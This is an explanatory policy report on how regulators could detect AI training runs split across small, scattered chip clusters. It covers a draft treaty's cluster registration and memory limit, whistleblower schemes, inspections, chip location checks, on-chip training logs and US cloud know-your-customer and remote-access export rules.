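The treaty enforces these limits by controlling chips, because a developer with only a few would need a long time to break the ban. Scher and colleagues calculate that 16 H100s would reach 10^22 FLOP in about a week but would need two years to reach 10^24. The treaty therefore lets owners keep up to 16 H100s, or other chips of the same total speed, without monitoring.

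### What counts as a cluster

Anything larger is a "covered chip cluster", which the owner's government must register. Chips belong to the same cluster if they meet any one of three conditions:

- they are in the same place;
- the connections between their machines add up to more than 25 gigabits per second;
- they are networked to work on a job together.

Under the first condition, three servers with eight H100s each form a covered cluster if they are in the same building. The second condition covers chips in different buildings that are joined by fast links. Scher and colleagues chose 25 gigabits per second because ordinary internet connections outside data centres are slower.

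The third condition matters most for split runs because it applies at any distance and any connection speed. Each of INTELLECT-1's servers was well below the limit, but under the treaty they would have been a single cluster of up to 112 chips.

Each government would have 120 days to submit its register, listing the location, type, number and serial numbers of the chips and how they are connected. It would update the register at least every 90 days and give two weeks' notice before anyone moved AI chips. Large data centres could stay where they are, under monitoring. Owners of small clusters might have to move their chips to a monitored facility and use them remotely.

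The US rule was part of Executive Order 14110, which was in force from October 2023 to January 2025. According to the trade publication DatacenterDynamics, it required companies to report clusters capable of 10^20 operations per second if the machines were in a single data centre with connections of over 100 gigabits per second. The 10^20 threshold is about 6,300 times the treaty's limit, or roughly 100,000 H100s by the treaty's way of counting. Because a cluster had to meet all of these conditions, machines in two different data centres could never count as one cluster. The government might have learned about the largest data centres from these reports, but not whether two of them were training the same model.

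### Forbidding and enforcing

The treaty's text already covered split runs, but MIRI's *Catching illicit distributed training operations during an AI pause* (2026) points out that this did not make the rule enforceable. If inspectors found one small cluster, its owner could deny using it for anything forbidden.

Above the limit, inspectors only have to count chips. If a building contains 40 H100s and the register doesn't list them, someone has broken the treaty, whatever the chips were used for. Below the limit, owning the chips is legal, so inspectors would have to show that separate clusters were part of the same training run, which is much harder.

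In a simulation of this loophole by Rahman, who also works at MIRI, scattered clusters too small to require registration could together exceed every existing compute threshold, though training this way cost more than conventional training.

### The memory limit

In response, MIRI amended the definition, which had originally set a limit only on a cluster's speed. The new version also covers any cluster whose chips have more than 1,280 gigabytes of memory in total, the amount in 16 H100s.

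Speed determines how quickly a cluster can train a model, but memory limits how large a model each DiLoCo worker can hold. Chips differ in their ratio of memory to speed, so a cluster could stay under a limit on speed and still hold a very large model.

Lucid Computing's estimates for its traffic-capping design assume 8 bytes of memory per parameter during training. At that rate, Birch's 200-billion-parameter model would need 1,600 gigabytes of memory. Under the amended rule, any cluster that held a full copy would have to register, however slow its chips were.

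A developer who wanted to avoid registration would then have two poor options. It could train a smaller model on more text, but beyond a certain point this uses computation inefficiently. Or it could divide each copy of the model among several sites, which adds traffic and loses some accuracy. Rahman estimates that, because of the memory limit, a developer would need about five times as many sites for a model of the same quality, and a 10^25 FLOP run would cost about 50% more. In an article published a month earlier, MIRI had said the cost would nearly double.

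The increase in sites is probably more important than the increase in cost. A developer determined enough to break a treaty might well pay 50% more, but it would also have to hide five times as many sites.

### Finding the clusters

Owners who intend to cheat won't register their clusters, so governments also have to search for them. Scher and colleagues would start with the largest clusters, then move to smaller ones.

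| Cluster size (H100-equivalents) | Time to reach 10^24 FLOP | Target for finding all such clusters | Usefulness of satellites |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 1.2 days | Day 1 | High |
| 1,000 | 12 days | Day 10 | Some |
| 100 | 117 days | Day 100 | None |
| 16 | 2 years | Year 2 | None |

In each row, the target is for the government to find the cluster at about the time it could complete a banned run, or slightly before. This schedule sets priorities sensibly if every cluster works alone, but it is too slow if clusters work together, because a group of small ones could complete a banned run long before the two-year target for finding them. It also conflicts with the treaty's own text, which gives governments 120 days to locate every covered cluster.

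The search for the smallest clusters would depend more on police work than on technology. Scher and colleagues rate undercover operations and black market monitoring as very useful to national authorities looking for clusters of 16 to 100 H100s. They rate sales records as very useful for finding clusters of 1,000 or more, but only somewhat useful for these small ones.

Smuggling also leaves a large gap in sales records. Scher and colleagues estimate that smugglers have probably already brought between 100,000 and 1 million H100s into China. Even 100,000 would be enough for more than 6,000 clusters at the treaty's limit.

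### How well the countermeasures might work

Rahman rates six countermeasures by how well they would work against companies and other non-state groups, how well they would work against governments, and how much they would burden everyone else.

| Measure | Against non-state groups | Against states | Burden on others |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chip register with location checks | High | Medium | Low |
| Whistleblower programmes | High | Low | Very low |
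| Memory limit of 1,280 gigabytes | Medium | Medium | Low |
| Challenge inspections | Medium | Medium | Low |
| Caps on internet speed | High | Low | Extreme |
| Monitoring of internet traffic | Very low | Very low | Medium |

Rahman recommends the first four. The ratings are one researcher's judgements, and nobody has tested these measures against a real split run.

The chip register in the table goes further than the treaty's register of clusters, because owners would have to report each chip when they acquired it, passed it on or scrapped it. The treaty calls only for "reasonable efforts" by governments to monitor sales of loose chips. Split runs are less efficient than conventional ones, so they need more chips in total, and a register that covered most of the world's chips would leave too few unregistered chips for a large secret run. Checks that verify roughly where a chip is would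 make the register harder to cheat. But many chips already in use can't support these checks, and Rahman expects this gap to last until those chips wear out or become obsolete.

Financial investigators could also look for these chips by tracing purchases. Rahman does not rate this method, but argues that private companies in market economies could hardly hide the purchases needed for a large split run, which would cost millions to billions of dollars including buildings and staff. Investigators could audit suspicious buyers, much as regulators look for structuring in banking. The argument is convincing for spending in the billions but less so for a few million dollars, which many ordinary companies spend on computers. When the method works, it also helps with attribution, because an invoice identifies a buyer.

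### Whistleblowers

A developer can run one large data centre with a small, trusted team. If the same chips are spread across hundreds of sites, the developer needs more people to rent the sites and to deliver, install and repair the equipment, and any of them might reveal the operation.

The arithmetic is the same as for an inspector's random checks. If each person independently has a 1% chance of reporting the run, the chance of at least one report is 18% with 20 people and 63% with 100. This is why Rahman expects the memory limit to make whistleblower programmes more effective, even though it doesn't encourage any particular person to come forward.

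This calculation probably overstates the benefit. A technician who installs two servers in a rented office sees a small, legal cluster and may not know that it is part of something larger. It may be that only a small group at headquarters knows the sites are linked, and that group need not grow as sites are added. A technician's report would still give inspectors an address, but to prove the link they would need someone from that group or evidence at the site.

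The number of sites also depends on the size of the run. According to MIRI's article, a split run is highly unlikely to stay secret, partly because it would need tens of thousands of sites. Rahman's later paper refers to hundreds or thousands of sites for a frontier-scale model. A run just above a legal threshold would need fewer, so the argument is weaker for such a run.

The draft treaty would protect informants from retaliation, cancel any confidentiality agreement that stopped them from reporting, and offer asylum to them and their families. It does not promise informants money, and Scher and colleagues note that cash rewards could look like paying citizens to betray their countries.

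Rahman favours rewarding informants and points to the US Securities and Exchange Commission, which pays them 10% to 30% of the resulting penalties. In May 2026 the US Senate passed a bill that would introduce a similar scheme for illegal chip exports. New Kerala's *US Senate Passes Chips Smuggling Bill to Curb China Exports* (2026) reports the same percentage range for the bill, which went next to the House of Representatives. The bill covers smuggled chips, not secret training, and Rahman proposes a parallel scheme for unauthorised runs.

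Rahman considers whistleblowers of little value against states, because a whistleblower programme run by one country can't easily reach people inside another country's secret project. Scher and colleagues rate them as very useful for international verification, since even a secretive state project employs many people and foreign inspectors have few other ways to learn about it. The ratings differ partly because Rahman has a national programme in mind, while the treaty would add asylum and an international channel for reports. But asylum helps only those who can get out of the country, so Rahman's lower rating seems more realistic for a state that watches its scientists closely.

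### Challenge inspections

A challenge inspection is a short-notice visit to a suspected site. Under the draft treaty, any member could request one, and the host country would have to let inspectors in within 24 hours of the decision to inspect. During that time, officials from another member could watch the site and search vehicles leaving it. This monitoring matters more for small clusters than for large ones, because a few servers fit in a van.

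Rahman thinks inspections are especially useful against split runs because evidence at one site could expose the others, so they are one of the few measures that might directly show that sites are linked. But inspectors would have to act quickly, because some newer training methods keep working after losing a site. Rahman therefore recommends that inspectors coordinate their visits across the whole suspected network. Kryś and colleagues list losing a reliable way to shut down a run among the main risks of distributed and decentralised training.

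The treaty allows at most 20 challenge inspections a year in any one country. That number has a precedent, as the United States and Russia each inspected the other's nuclear sites up to 18 times a year under their last arms treaty. But nuclear sites are few and large. With hundreds of possible clusters to check, inspectors could visit only those for which they already had good evidence.

A bigger problem is that the treaty's Executive Council must approve every inspection by consensus, and its first members would be the United States and China. Either could veto an inspection on its own territory. Both would still have their own intelligence services, and a veto would look suspicious, but it would leave inspectors with no right to enter.

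### How reliable the simulation is

The case for the memory limit relies on a simulation that goes far beyond anything researchers have tested. Rahman based the simulation's main efficiency estimates on experiments with models of up to 16 billion parameters and at most 16 copies training at once. The simulated runs use models 10 to 300 times larger and up to 250 times as many copies.

Covenant-72B provides one useful check on the simulator. It appeared after Rahman had built the first version, and it performed as well as predicted or better. However, it was far below the European threshold. Rahman considers it a robust finding that split runs could cross existing thresholds, but the exact figures are very uncertain above 10^26 FLOP. The estimates of model quality could be too high or too low.

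Some of the assumptions favour the developer. The simulation assumes that there is enough good training text and that every worker finishes on time. It also allows a run to last about two years, based on an Epoch AI formula for how long a run can last before a later one with better technology overtakes it:

T = 1 / (g_H + g_S + g_I).

The three terms are the yearly growth rates of chip performance per dollar, software efficiency and spending, expressed as natural logarithms. At today's rates, T is about four and a half months. Rahman assumes that a treaty would slow this growth to 6%, 50% and 3% a year, which would make T 740 days. A successful treaty would therefore give a secret run more time before its model became outdated. Cloud providers might have to keep their records for longer than the 18 months that Seferis and Fist's scheme implies. A longer run would also give whistleblowers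 and inspectors more time to find it.

Rahman is a colleague of the people who wrote the treaty, and Scher commented on the simulation. No outside group has yet tested the simulation or the amendment's estimated effects.

### Objections to the treaty

The register would affect many people who have no interest in building dangerous AI. MIRI's *Summary* (2026) describes 16 H100s, which cost around $500,000 in 2025, as about the size of a cluster at a well-funded university lab. Scher and colleagues don't think moving small clusters into shared facilities would be too burdensome, since many researchers already rent chips remotely. But it might be too burdensome for hospitals or companies that keep their own machines to protect their data.

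The burden would also grow as chips improve. Rahman says that ordinary eight-chip servers fall well below the memory limit, which is true of H100 servers, which have 640 gigabytes, but not of B200 servers. A single server with eight B200s, the minimum for joining Covenant's run, would exceed both limits. Based on Rahman's figures for a rack of closely related chips, it would have the speed of about 18 H100s and more than 1,500 gigabytes of memory.

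Better training methods would instead push the limit down. If the computation needed for a given level of ability kept falling threefold a year, the limit would have to fall from 16 H100s to less than one within three years to give the same protection, and governments would have to monitor ordinary computers. This is one reason the treaty would also restrict research, including research on split training that could let developers avoid monitored facilities. The register might not remain workable without those restrictions, which many scientists would strongly oppose.

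Scher and colleagues acknowledge other drawbacks. The treaty would give up some of the benefits of better AI, could expose companies' and governments' secrets to inspectors, and would create powers that an authoritarian government could abuse. They argue that uncontrolled development carries a greater risk of authoritarian rule, because it could leave the most powerful technology in the hands of a few people.

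Members would stop selling AI chips to countries that refuse to join and could impose sanctions on them. As a last resort, the treaty would permit cyber or military attacks on facilities developing superintelligence. Attackers would first need to locate those facilities, and destroying any one site might not stop a split run.

The most basic doubt is whether such a treaty will ever exist. Scher and colleagues say the political will is missing. MIRI replies that many policies lack political will until a crisis or a shift in public opinion suddenly creates it, and suggests that the United States and China begin by tracking chips at home and sharing limited information. Either country could start a domestic register of clusters without waiting for the other, but the register would cover only the part of a split run inside that country's borders.

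## Locating chips and linking them to one model

A register records where chips should be. The chips themselves could supply signed messages that let an inspector estimate where each chip is, and logs of the models each chip has held in memory. Nvidia already makes some customers install software that can report locations. The logs are still only a design, but unlike locations, they could tie chips in different countries to one training run.

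### Locating a chip by timing its replies

GPS is a poor way to locate AI chips. Satellite signals often can't get through the walls of a data centre, as AI Frontiers' *Can “Location Verification” Stop AI Chip Smuggling?* points out, and they are easy to fake. Brass and Aarne, writing for the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), a think tank, recommend timing messages instead. The method in IAPS's *Location Verification for AI Chips* (2024) works like this:

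1. A *landmark*, which is a trusted server in a known place, sends the chip an unpredictable number.
2. The chip signs the number with a secret key stored inside it and sends it back.
3. The landmark checks the signature, which shows that the reply came from that chip, and notes how long the exchange took.
4. The landmark converts the time into a maximum distance.

Light in optical fibre covers about 200 km per millisecond. If the round trip takes t milliseconds, the signal had t/2 for each direction, so the chip is at most

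D = 200 × t/2 = 100t

kilometres away. A round trip of 10 milliseconds puts the chip within 1,000 km of the landmark.

Suppose a Japanese company buys a chip that it may not resell to China, and the nearest landmark is in Osaka. If the chip is in a Tokyo data centre, its message typically takes 4.665 milliseconds to reach the landmark. The chip must therefore be within 933 km of Osaka, which rules out China. If the chip is in Shanghai, the message typically takes 24.24 milliseconds, which shows only that the chip is within 4,848 km. Shanghai is much closer to Osaka than that, but internet traffic seldom takes the shortest route and the equipment along the way adds delay. The second result is a reason to investigate because the chip could be in China, but it doesn't prove that the chip is there.

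A fast reply is therefore strong evidence that a chip is nearby. Slow replies are weak evidence of location because delay depends on more than distance. IAPS found that a round trip between Seoul and Shanghai takes about as long as one between Seoul and Bratislava, even though Bratislava is roughly nine times as far away. IAPS also acknowledges that a well-resourced opponent could distort the timings. A stricter test would assume that signals travel at the speed of light in a vacuum, the fastest possible speed, but more than half of honest chips might then fail.

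IAPS estimates that a few dozen landmarks could be enough to check whether chips are outside restricted countries, and that setting up the system and running it for several years would cost less than $1 million.

### What a location leaves open

Two of the workers in the earlier Alder example were in Ireland and Ohio. Both would pass a location check, but neither result would be evidence that the chips were training a model, let alone the same one. The check also doesn't identify who is using the chips. A register could add the buyer's name, but the buyer of a rented chip is the cloud provider. TecnoAndroid's *Nvidia Fleet Intelligence obbligatorio per i neocloud esteri* (2026) makes a similar point about export controls, that a company can use chips abroad without importing any.

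Timing is also too coarse to show that two chips share a building. Errors range from about 10 km to 1,000 km, depending on the method and the number of nearby landmarks. IAPS considers it impractical to spot large clusters if the error exceeds a few kilometres.

Location checks are better suited to keeping a chip register accurate. If a chip's reply times suddenly change, its owner may have moved it, and if several hundred chips stop replying at once, inspectors can start by investigating those chips.

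### The Chip Security Act and Nvidia's software

The main attempt to make such checks compulsory is the Chip Security Act, which US Senator Tom Cotton introduced in May 2025. Transformer's *Chip location verification is the new export control battleground* describes how the idea gained support that July, when the White House's AI Action Plan called on the government to explore location checks.

The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved its version of the Chip Security Act by 42 votes to 0 in March 2026, but accounts differ on what that version required. ZDNet Korea's *칩 보안법, 美하원 외교위 통과...엔비디아·AMD에 '밀수방지' 의무화* (2026) describes a light approach that would not force companies to build in location tracking or remote shutdown. Asianet Newsable's *US House panel passes Chip Security Act to curb semiconductor smuggling* summarises a press release from the House's China committee that lists location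 verification among the bill's requirements.

Eastland reports in *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia, chip sales* that the later version of the act would direct the Commerce Department to require either location tracking or inventory monitoring for advanced chips sent abroad. In early December 2026, congressional leaders cleared the act for inclusion in the annual defence bill. Congress still has to pass that bill, but it has passed one every year for half a century.

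Nvidia has introduced Fleet Intelligence ahead of any legal requirement, and presents it mainly as a free tool for managing data centres. The customer installs open-source software that sends readings such as temperature, power and faults to Nvidia's cloud service. The software also performs *hardware attestation*, in which the chip signs a description of its own firmware (the low-level software that controls it) and Nvidia compares this with the expected firmware. A pass shows that the chip is genuine and its configuration is unaltered, but not what the chip is computing.

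In November 2026, Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia tightens tracking of AI GPUs in Southeast Asia* reported that cloud providers in the region had to enrol in Fleet Intelligence to become official Nvidia partners. On 30 November, Nvidia announced that it would require the program at all "neoclouds" (companies that specialise in renting out AI chips) outside the United States. It gave no timetable and didn't explain how it would establish locations during government audits. A year earlier, though, Tom's Hardware had reported that the software used network delays and other readings.

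The program covers more than 100,000 GPUs, according to TechRadar's *Buying Nvidia GPUs overseas now comes with new strict guidelines attached*. A training run the size of Grok 4's would need about that many H100s. Nvidia also plans to inspect customers' sites after delivery. Signed replies would make these inspections more reliable, which matters because US prosecutors allege that people associated with the server maker Super Micro deceived inspectors while diverting about $2.5 billion worth of servers to China.

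Trade associations have called chip tracking untested. The CAIS Action Fund, which campaigns for location checks, replies that prototypes already work on H100s and that Nvidia has called the technology feasible. Nvidia's rollout is strong evidence that the software can be built, but its customers choose to install it. A check that an unwilling customer can't defeat is much harder to build, and there is less evidence that it can be done.

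### Snapshots of a model in training

A chip that trains a model has to hold at least part of it in memory. Shavit (2023), in *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?*, proposes using this to show afterwards what the chip was doing. (Chinchilla is a language model that took about 6 × 10^23 FLOP to train.) The procedure has five steps:

1. **Log.** At random moments, the chip's firmware pauses it and copies the model parameters in its memory to the owner's storage. It then calculates a hash of the copy, the kind of short code that network taps would also use, and stores this where the owner can't change it.
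2. **Sample.** Inspectors choose chips at random, check their serial numbers, look for signs of tampering and read the hashes.
3. **Explain.** For each hash, the developer must produce the matching parameters and a *training transcript*. This contains the settings, the training data in order, and copies of the model saved along the way.
4. **Re-run.** Inspectors pick a few pairs of consecutive saved copies. Starting from the first of each pair, they repeat the training and check that they end up close to the second. They can't expect an exact match, because the same calculation can come out slightly differently on different occasions.
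5. **Compare with the rules.** A transcript that passes gives the total computation, which inspectors can check against a legal threshold. It also shows what data the developer used.

The developer doesn't have to directly reveal its secrets to the inspectors. It first gives them only hashes of the transcript, and the re-running happens on a small cluster that both sides trust and that has no outside connection.

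Shavit would also require every run to start from random parameters that inspectors can reproduce. A developer then couldn't present the second half of a long run as a new run, so inspectors could detect sequential structuring from a single job, without the months of billing records that Seferis and Fist's scheme needs. But the requirement would cause problems for anyone who fine-tunes a downloaded model, because they would not have the original developer's transcript.

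The fourth step is the least certain. Researchers have found ways to defeat earlier tests of this kind, which were meant to prove who had trained a model. The problem is harder in Shavit's version, because the developer has the real transcript to work from and may be willing to use more computation on a false one than on the original run. But inspectors have an advantage, because the developer has to commit to a transcript before knowing how they will test it. Shavit suggests that developers also commit to their data and settings before training starts, but this is difficult with reinforcement learning, where much of the data doesn't exist until the model produces it.

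### Linking chips in different countries

Shavit says the scheme covers runs split across several data centres or cloud providers, as long as they all use high-end chips. But the paper appeared in March 2023, before DiLoCo, and low-communication training changes what the logs can show.

In ordinary data parallelism, every worker has the same parameters after each step. If a chip in Ireland and one in Ohio each logged a hash of the same part of the model after the same step, the hashes would be identical, and an inspector could link the chips without seeing the model.

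In DiLoCo, the workers' copies of the model match only briefly between rounds and differ as soon as the next round begins. Any difference changes a hash completely, so the hashes of two workers' copies would look unrelated during a round. Shavit's calculations assume that each chip takes a snapshot about once every ten days. At that rate, two workers would almost never log the same parameters, and comparing hashes would miss nearly every DiLoCo run.

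The transcripts are more promising. Inspectors can re-run the steps within a round using one worker's own data. At the end of the round, however, the parameters jump to values that depend on every worker's update. Inspectors can't reproduce that jump unless the transcript includes the other updates, so an accurate transcript from Ohio would show that other workers existed and what they sent. Inspectors in Ireland could look for the same updates in the transcripts there. This follows from how the two methods work, but someone would need to test it on a real DiLoCo run.

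If Ireland refused to cooperate, the Ohio transcript would still show that updates had come from elsewhere, though perhaps not which site they came from or who sent them. One country's cooperation might therefore be enough to discover that a run was split, but not to calculate its total compute or identify who ran the rest.

Inspectors could also compare the models directly inside the trusted cluster. Two workers in the same run should have very similar parameters. But two companies' models would also have very similar parameters if the companies had independently fine-tuned the same open model, so similarity alone would not prove a link.

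### How many chips to inspect

Inspectors need to find only one chip from a run. If a fraction f of all chips took part and the inspectors choose n at random, the chance of finding at least one is

1 − (1 − f)^n.

If 1% of chips took part in the run, a random sample of 300 chips has about a 95% chance (1 − 0.99^300) of including at least one of them. A sampled chip is useful only if it logged a snapshot during the run. If each chip logs a snapshot every ten days on average, 95% of chips would log one within a month. Allowing for the other 5% lowers the chance of detection to about 94%.

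Splitting a run across providers means inspectors have to check more GPUs. In the earlier example, Birch rented about 780 GPUs from each of three providers. Suppose each provider has 100,000. If Birch had rented all 2,340 from one provider, sampling 300 GPUs there would have had a 99.9% chance of finding at least one of Birch's. With the run split, sampling 300 at a single provider has a 90% chance, and inspectors would need to sample 300 at each of the three to reach 99.9%. If owners might be colluding, Shavit recommends treating all of them as one large owner and sampling from the whole pool.

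The number of inspections looks manageable for large runs. Shavit calculates that checking 771 chips a year, out of 100,000 belonging to one owner, would give a 90% chance of catching a run of about 10^25 FLOP within a month of its end. Doing the same for 10 million chips worldwide, each three times as fast as an H100, would mean checking about 232,000 a year. If each inspector could check 1,000 a year, that would take 232 inspectors, fewer than the 280 the International Atomic Energy Agency had in 2021.

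These figures apply only to runs at least twice as large as the threshold, because a snapshot taken early in a run shows a model still below the threshold. They would not apply to Birch's run, which is 1.2 times the European threshold. A regulator could cover runs like Birch's by sampling as if the threshold were half as high, which would require about twice as many inspections.

### Chips that are not on the list

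The guarantee fails if the run's chips are missing from the list that inspectors sample from. If none of them are on it, f is zero, and so is the chance of detection, however many chips inspectors check. If nine in ten are missing, f falls from 1% to about 0.1%, and a sample of 300 chips has only a 26% chance of including one from the run.

Shavit proposes a directory of who owns every AI chip, similar to the chip register Rahman recommends. Governments would count chips at the factory and track each one to its final owner. Production is concentrated enough to make this feasible. In 2023, fewer than two dozen plants in the world could make chips advanced enough for efficient training. If chips disappeared on the way, the last company to hold them would be responsible.

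A directory that starts at the factory does little about chips already sold. Shavit wrote in 2023 that hundreds of thousands of such chips existed, that many lacked the necessary security features, and that governments might be unable to find them. Older chips gradually matter less as newer ones get faster. But Nvidia's attestation service supports only its two latest generations of chips and not the H100, which is still fast enough for a run above the European threshold.

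Some listed chips would also have to be exempt from monitoring. AI chips do other work, such as climate modelling, and Shavit knew of no straightforward way to tell from the chip itself which jobs should produce snapshots. Until there is one, the guarantee would cover only chips whose owners agreed to have them monitored. The sensor-based classifiers described earlier might help identify exempt chips that were training a model.

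### What governments would still have to build

Baker and colleagues count logs on the chip as one of six layers of verification, each of which could in principle be enough by itself.

| Layer | What inspectors would use | Main obstacle |
|---|---|---|
| Security features in chips | Logs of the chip's activity | Chipmakers need to adopt secure designs that rival countries can check |
| Network taps | Data exchanged between chips | Nobody can yet reliably confirm that the data match the declared work |
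| Sensors | Power use and other physical signs | Needs new sensors, tamper-proof enclosures and better estimates of normal power use |
| Whistleblowers | Reports from staff | Depends on how many people know and how loyal they are |
| Interviews | Inconsistencies in what staff say | Depends on how well they can lie |
| National intelligence | Informants, hacking and intercepted messages | Other countries can't easily check the findings |

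Baker and colleagues expect that cheaters could probably get around the first three layers until researchers make substantial progress. Their list of things to build includes tests for fake training code and data, and the trusted cluster that Shavit's scheme needs. Some taps and sensors could be added to existing chips, including those already sold.

Finding scattered chips is a separate problem, because taps and sensors can't lead inspectors to an unknown site. Whistleblowers and intelligence agencies can reveal such sites, and these layers of verification need the least new technology. Baker and colleagues analyze only the use of thousands of chips for several months. Birch's run as a whole is that large, but none of its three parts is.

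*Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* cites an estimate that new chip features would take 18 months to four years to develop, and another four years to reach enough chips. If chipmakers started now, enough chips would have the features between 2032 and 2034. By the extrapolations given earlier, a run over the internet could cross the European threshold several years before then.

### Tampering, secrecy and control over hardware

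Shavit accepts that a determined owner could defeat a chip's security, since owners have unlimited time alone with their chips. Physical inspection can catch most such attacks because they damage the chip in ways that are very hard to hide. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* likewise argues that the aim should be to make tampering evident, as in nuclear inspections, because making it impossible is unrealistic. Both approaches require inspectors to be able to visit the chips.

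The secret keys used in location checks are vulnerable too. *GPU Fingerprinting for Location Verification* (Tee and Happel) proposes identifying each GPU by small physical differences instead of a stored key. The prototype recognised GPUs with up to 100% accuracy, but only in small-scale tests.

Countries also have to trust whoever made the chip. China would rely on firmware from an American company to protect its developers' secrets and report accurately. Baker and colleagues propose letting both sides examine the design and confirm that the finished chip matches it, but researchers also can't yet reliably confirm that match.

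A system that locates chips could also become a way to switch them off. IAPS discusses chips that would stop working, or slow down, if they couldn't prove they were in a permitted place. Fleet Intelligence can't do this. Jacobs explains in *Nvidia's new monitoring software shows where AI GPUs are running worldwide* that Nvidia left the ability out to calm fears of a hidden "kill switch". Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia develops software-based tracking for AI GPUs to quash smuggling concerns* reports that China's main cybersecurity regulator had already summoned Nvidia for questioning over such functions by the time the company's tracking software became public. Baker and colleagues suggest requiring several parties to approve any enforcement action, so that no single government or company could disable another country's chips.

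Shavit leaves personal computers out of the scheme because monitoring them would mean surveillance of private citizens. That limit is reasonable, but runs like those of Pluralis used mostly consumer graphics chips, which would log no snapshots and which inspectors would never sample.

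## US rules for identifying cloud customers

Chip logs might show that two workers trained the same model, but they would not include the name of the customer who rented the chips, which is in the cloud provider's account files. US providers have had no general duty to verify customers' names, though an export rule that took effect in November 2026 has begun to change this for some foreign customers.

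In 2023, the policy researchers Janet Egan and Lennart Heim proposed extending know-your-customer (KYC) checks from banking to computing power. Providers would verify the identity of any customer whose use passed a set threshold of computation, keep records, and report high-risk customers to the government. Officials would set the threshold with industry and revise it as models grew, so that small developers never faced the checks. Egan and Heim also saw an advantage over controls on chip sales, because a provider can cut off access to a rented chip at any time.

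### The Commerce Department's 2024 proposal

In January 2024, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the part of the Commerce Department that runs US export controls, proposed a rule with three main duties for American cloud providers:

- **Customer identification:** the provider would find out whether each customer and its beneficial owners were foreign, and verify the identity of those who were.
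- **Resellers:** the provider would make sure that foreign companies reselling its services ran similar checks, and stop dealing with those that didn't.
- **Training reports:** the provider would tell the department when a foreign person trained a large model that could help with cyberattacks.

Each training report would have included the customer's name, address, means and source of payment, email addresses, telephone numbers and IP addresses (Lu, 2025, *Compute Monitoring*, Harvard Journal of Law & Technology).

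The proposal relied on two executive orders. The identity checks were based on an order President Trump signed in January 2021 to stop foreign hackers from renting American servers anonymously. The training reports came from President Biden's 2023 order on AI, which Trump revoked in January 2025. Trump left the 2021 order in place, but the department has never issued a final rule.

The proposal defined a training run as a person's transaction with a provider to train a model, so a run split across three clouds would have counted as three separate runs. It would still have helped with split runs in one respect, because the duty to report depended on the model's characteristics. One of the main categories was general-purpose models with at least tens of billions of parameters. Since each DiLoCo worker holds the whole model, three providers could each have reported a model of the same size,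 and officials could have compared the payment details.

That assumes the providers knew the size of the model. Trade associations including CCIA (2024), which represents computer and communications companies, objected that providers do not readily have information about their customers' training practices. They also asked the department to consider limiting the reports to customers from countries of concern. Even the full proposal would have left out training by American companies, so it could not have produced a complete list of large runs.

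### The Remote Access Security Act

US export law was written for goods that cross borders. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) advised in 2009 that providing computing capacity over a network was not subject to its rules, and confirmed this in 2014, according to The Legal 500's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule On Remote Access To Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026). A Chinese company that could not buy an advanced chip could therefore rent one abroad.

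The Remote Access Security Act would add remote access to the activities that the Commerce Department may control. The bill's text in the Congressional Record (*Remote Access Security Act*, 2026) defines remote access as a foreign person's use of a controlled item over a network from somewhere other than the item's location, if the department decides that the use could seriously threaten national security or foreign policy. The bill would not itself ban rentals or list the customer details that providers must collect. It would let BIS write rules and require licences. In *The Geopolitical Debates Over Controlling Cloud Compute*, Tan (2026) expects that providers would then have to verify both their buyers and the people who actually used the chips.

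The House passed the bill by 369 votes to 22 on 12 January 2026 and sent it to the Senate Banking Committee (The Lobby News, *H.R. 2683*). An earlier version passed the House in 2024 but stalled in the Senate. The current bill had not become law by mid-November 2026, and it will lapse if Congress doesn't pass it before the new Congress meets in January 2027.

Both parties support the bill. Its lead sponsors are Republican Mike Lawler and Democrat Jasmine Crockett in the House, and Republican David McCormick and Democrat Ron Wyden in the Senate. Supporters argue that it makes no sense to ban selling a chip to a company but let that company rent it. FDD Action, which campaigns for a hard line on China, adds in *H.R. 2683 / S. 3519, Remote Access Security Act* (2026) that closing this gap means requiring providers to carry out KYC checks. The *Remote Access Security Act Letter to Senate* (2026)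 from ARI, which advocates AI regulation, calls the bill a measured update that creates no new restrictions.

The opposition comes mostly from industry and from foreign governments that dislike American control over data centres on their soil. ITI (2025), a trade association for technology companies, says the bill could harm American competitiveness and needs more work. Tan reports other objections, including that China could retaliate by withholding rare earths and that data centres in Southeast Asia might switch to Chinese chips to avoid the paperwork.

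The objection most relevant to detection is that identification rules could drive foreign customers away from American clouds and put their records out of the US government's reach. US law lets the government collect information from American cloud providers about foreigners abroad, so a Chinese developer who trains on an American cloud is easier to watch than one who trains at home. Tan considers the value of this access an open question, but losing it would make it harder to know who is training what.

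People also disagree about how much new power BIS needs. Senator McCormick's office (2025) said BIS had no authority to require a licence for remote access. Tan argues that BIS could already restrict foreign data centres by attaching conditions to the chips they import, and that its tools were weak mainly for data centres inside the United States. If Tan is right, the bill matters most for American sites. IAPS supports the bill but warns in *Remote Access Security Act (RASA)* that the Senate version defines cloud infrastructure too narrowly.

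### The November 2026 rule

In mid-November, BIS (2026) went ahead without the bill and announced a rule on remote access to advanced chips, written at the direction of the Treasury and the National Security Council. The rule took effect on 19 November, and the public can comment on it until 19 January 2027.

The rule applies to data centres outside the United States that use American-controlled chips. A chip seller needs a licence if it knows that a data centre provides, or will provide, more than a certain amount of computing power to companies with headquarters, or an ultimate parent, in Macau or a country under a US arms embargo, such as China, Russia or Iran. BIS measures this power in *total processing performance* (TPP):

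TPP of a chip = 2 × peak multiply-accumulate rate × bit length of the operation.

The limit is 12 million TPP, added up over all the chips. *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (The National Law Review, 2026) calculates that an H100 has a TPP of 15,832, so 758 of them exceed the limit. Birch, the invented company that split its run among three providers, rented about 780 H100s from each. If Birch had a Chinese parent and all three data centres were abroad, each data centre would be slightly over the limit on its own.

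TPP measures speed, so the rule doesn't depend on an estimate of how much training a customer has done. At the speeds Epoch AI assumes, 758 H100s would take about eight and a half months to reach the European threshold.

The limit also applies across "linked data centers", which WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) describes as separate data centres that share resources and workloads "as a unified whole". A digital link between them is enough, whereas under Biden's order on AI, two distant data centres could never count as one cluster. The definition seems to fit the workers in a split run, though BIS may have to say whether sites that exchange updates only every half hour are a unified whole. Applying the limit would also require someone to discover the link.

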